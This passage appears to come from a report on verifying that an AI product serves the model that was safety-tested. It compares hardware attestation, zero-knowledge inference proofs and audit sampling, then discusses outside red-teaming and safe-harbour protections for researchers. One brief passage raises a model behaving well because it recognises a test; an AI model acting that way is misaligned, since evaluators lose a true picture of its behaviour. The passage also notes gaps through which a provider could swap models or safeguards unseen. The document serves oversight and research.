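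*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from this protection at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. If the measured software also includes the classifiers and the code that sends every request through them, one report could cover these as well as the model. The measurement has to include the weights too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models, has built a system to guarantee this for its own customers.

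However, a hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so someone trustworthy has to inspect the software first. Customers must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and Song points out that the method ties them to particular chips. According to the survey, this hardware isn't designed to resist an attacker with physical access. That is a serious weakness when the company being checked owns the machines.

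### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model produced a reply. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private numbers, here the model's weights.

The provider first *commits* to the weights by publishing a fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. To prove that a reply came from those weights, it records the model's calculation and encodes the record so that an error anywhere would spread through most of the encoded version. The checker then needs to examine only a few unpredictably chosen places.

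Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
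| Extra computation | About 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is a large improvement, but it still takes too much computation to use on every reply of a busy product.

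FlashProve also proves less than a customer might assume. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model predicts is most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. The proof still passes if the provider cuts a reply short.

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On two sets of text, that version's top-ranked token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A provider that honestly served the ordinary model could therefore fail roughly one in 11 to 15 single-token checks. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that it doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

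The competing systems make different compromises. Sable proves every token, including the random choices and where the reply stops. This takes 41 to 50 times the normal computing time and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable would also leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the calculation the product ran, and it also commits the provider to a hidden system prompt and a reasoning budget. But at its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass.

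### Checking one reply against a fingerprint

A developer can commit to a model before a safety test by publishing a hash of its weights. *The unverifiable model trust optimisation*, by aneralabs, explains that the hash doesn't show that the developer used those weights for any particular request. A signed reply shows only that the developer signed it.

The evaluator therefore needs the first proofs during the test, when each answer to a test prompt should come with a proof for 9f3a. Otherwise, the evaluator would have only the developer's word that 9f3a was the model being tested. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose packaging such proofs for a whole benchmark to show that a fixed set of private weights produced the published score.

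After the release, a customer asks the product to explain a line of code and receives a reply with a proof. The customer's computer runs the checking program on the fingerprint, the full prompt, the reply and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects the proof in about 17 seconds. If the developer had used a cheaper model with the fingerprint b27c, the reply could pass only if the checked tokens happened to be ones that the model with the fingerprint 9f3a would also have produced. If the developer had retrained the model since the test, the model would need a new fingerprint, and the customer could see that it didn't match the one in the test report.

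To save money, the developer could prove only a random sample of replies, chosen by an auditor after they are sent. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of its replies, 29 sampled proofs would give a 95% chance of exposing this. If it had done so for 1%, the auditor would need 299 for the same chance. These sample sizes assume that a proof always exposes a swapped reply, which checking one token can't guarantee.

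### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof for the fingerprint 9f3a shows which weights produced the checked part of a reply, but two products with the same weights can behave very differently. For example, if Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights, replies from both would match the same fingerprint despite their different safeguards. A proof would have worked just as well in Anthropic's hacking tests, where the classifiers were off.

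Even FlashProve-Next does not cover external classifiers unless the provider commits to them separately. A complete check would also have to show that the product applied the classifiers' decisions.

Permissions are even harder to check because customers set many of them on their own systems. If an agent's reply contains a command to read private Slack messages, a proof can confirm which model wrote the command, but not that the user had allowed it, that anyone approved it or that the software carried it out.

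Proof that the served model is the one that was tested doesn't make the test any better. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the customer has strong evidence that they are using the tested model, but the test it passed was a poor one.

| Part of the product | Comparing answers | Secure hardware | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Detects many swaps, but can miss close relatives | Covered if the measurement includes them | Covered for the tokens checked |
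| System prompt | Some tests detect changes | Covered if the measurement includes it | Only if the checker knows the full prompt |
| Classifiers | Only if they change the sampled answers | Covered if the measured software includes them | Not covered |
| User's permissions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Quality of the safety test | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

An auditor at the second of the four proposed assurance levels would check the company's records for these gaps. Outsiders who can't see those records have to test the product itself.

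### Testing the live product

Some testers have the developer's permission. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers several versions of the classifiers that block jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Testers with this kind of access can find flaws that an outsider would miss, but the developer knows who is testing and chooses what to supply.

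A researcher with an ordinary account gets the same product as customers, but usually has no permission to attack it. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, in effect threatening researchers with bans or legal action. For example, the terms bar researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security.

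Bans make it especially hard to gather enough data. A researcher would need about 300 attempts to support a 99% blocking claim like the one in the audit example, and each attempt looks like misuse. A company that enforces its rules well may close the account after the first few, leaving too little data to support any conclusion. In a talk on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the researcher Shayne Longpre said that people had lost accounts at many companies. Others avoid the work because they fear a ban or want a job at one of them.

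### A safe harbour for researchers

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments to researchers who test models in good faith and in the public interest. The legal commitment is not to take legal action against them, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

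More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had done so.

The newest proposal comes from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying researchers to report security flaws. In January 2026, it launched a framework that gives companies and researchers shared terms for authorising tests of AI systems (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Because it is an industry framework, researchers still depend on developers to adopt it.

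Existing legal protection is narrower. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said four years before the article that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It may also be unclear whether "security research" includes testing how a chatbot answers dangerous questions.

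Developers have good reasons for caution. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the academic paper behind the proposal, acknowledges that companies use these rules to deter misuse. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and the company's software receives the same suspicious requests from both. A working jailbreak that leaks is dangerous even if the person who found it meant well.

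These concerns are a weak argument against the legal commitment. A developer that promises not to sue honest researchers can still block their requests and take action against anyone who misuses what they find. Promising to keep accounts open is harder, because a ban is one of the main ways to stop a persistent attacker.

Some developers already offer vetted researchers special access, but the paper considers these programmes inadequate because they are poorly funded, admit a narrow range of people and aren't independent of the companies' interests. They are also flawed as a way to check a product, because a company that knows which accounts belong to researchers could give those accounts different safeguards.

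As a compromise, researchers could register their accounts and test plans with an independent body, such as a university, that keeps the list secret from the developer. If the developer suspended a registered account, the body would confirm that the work was legitimate and ask the developer to restore it. The developer could still stop a suspicious session immediately, but until it did, the researcher would be testing the same product as everyone else.
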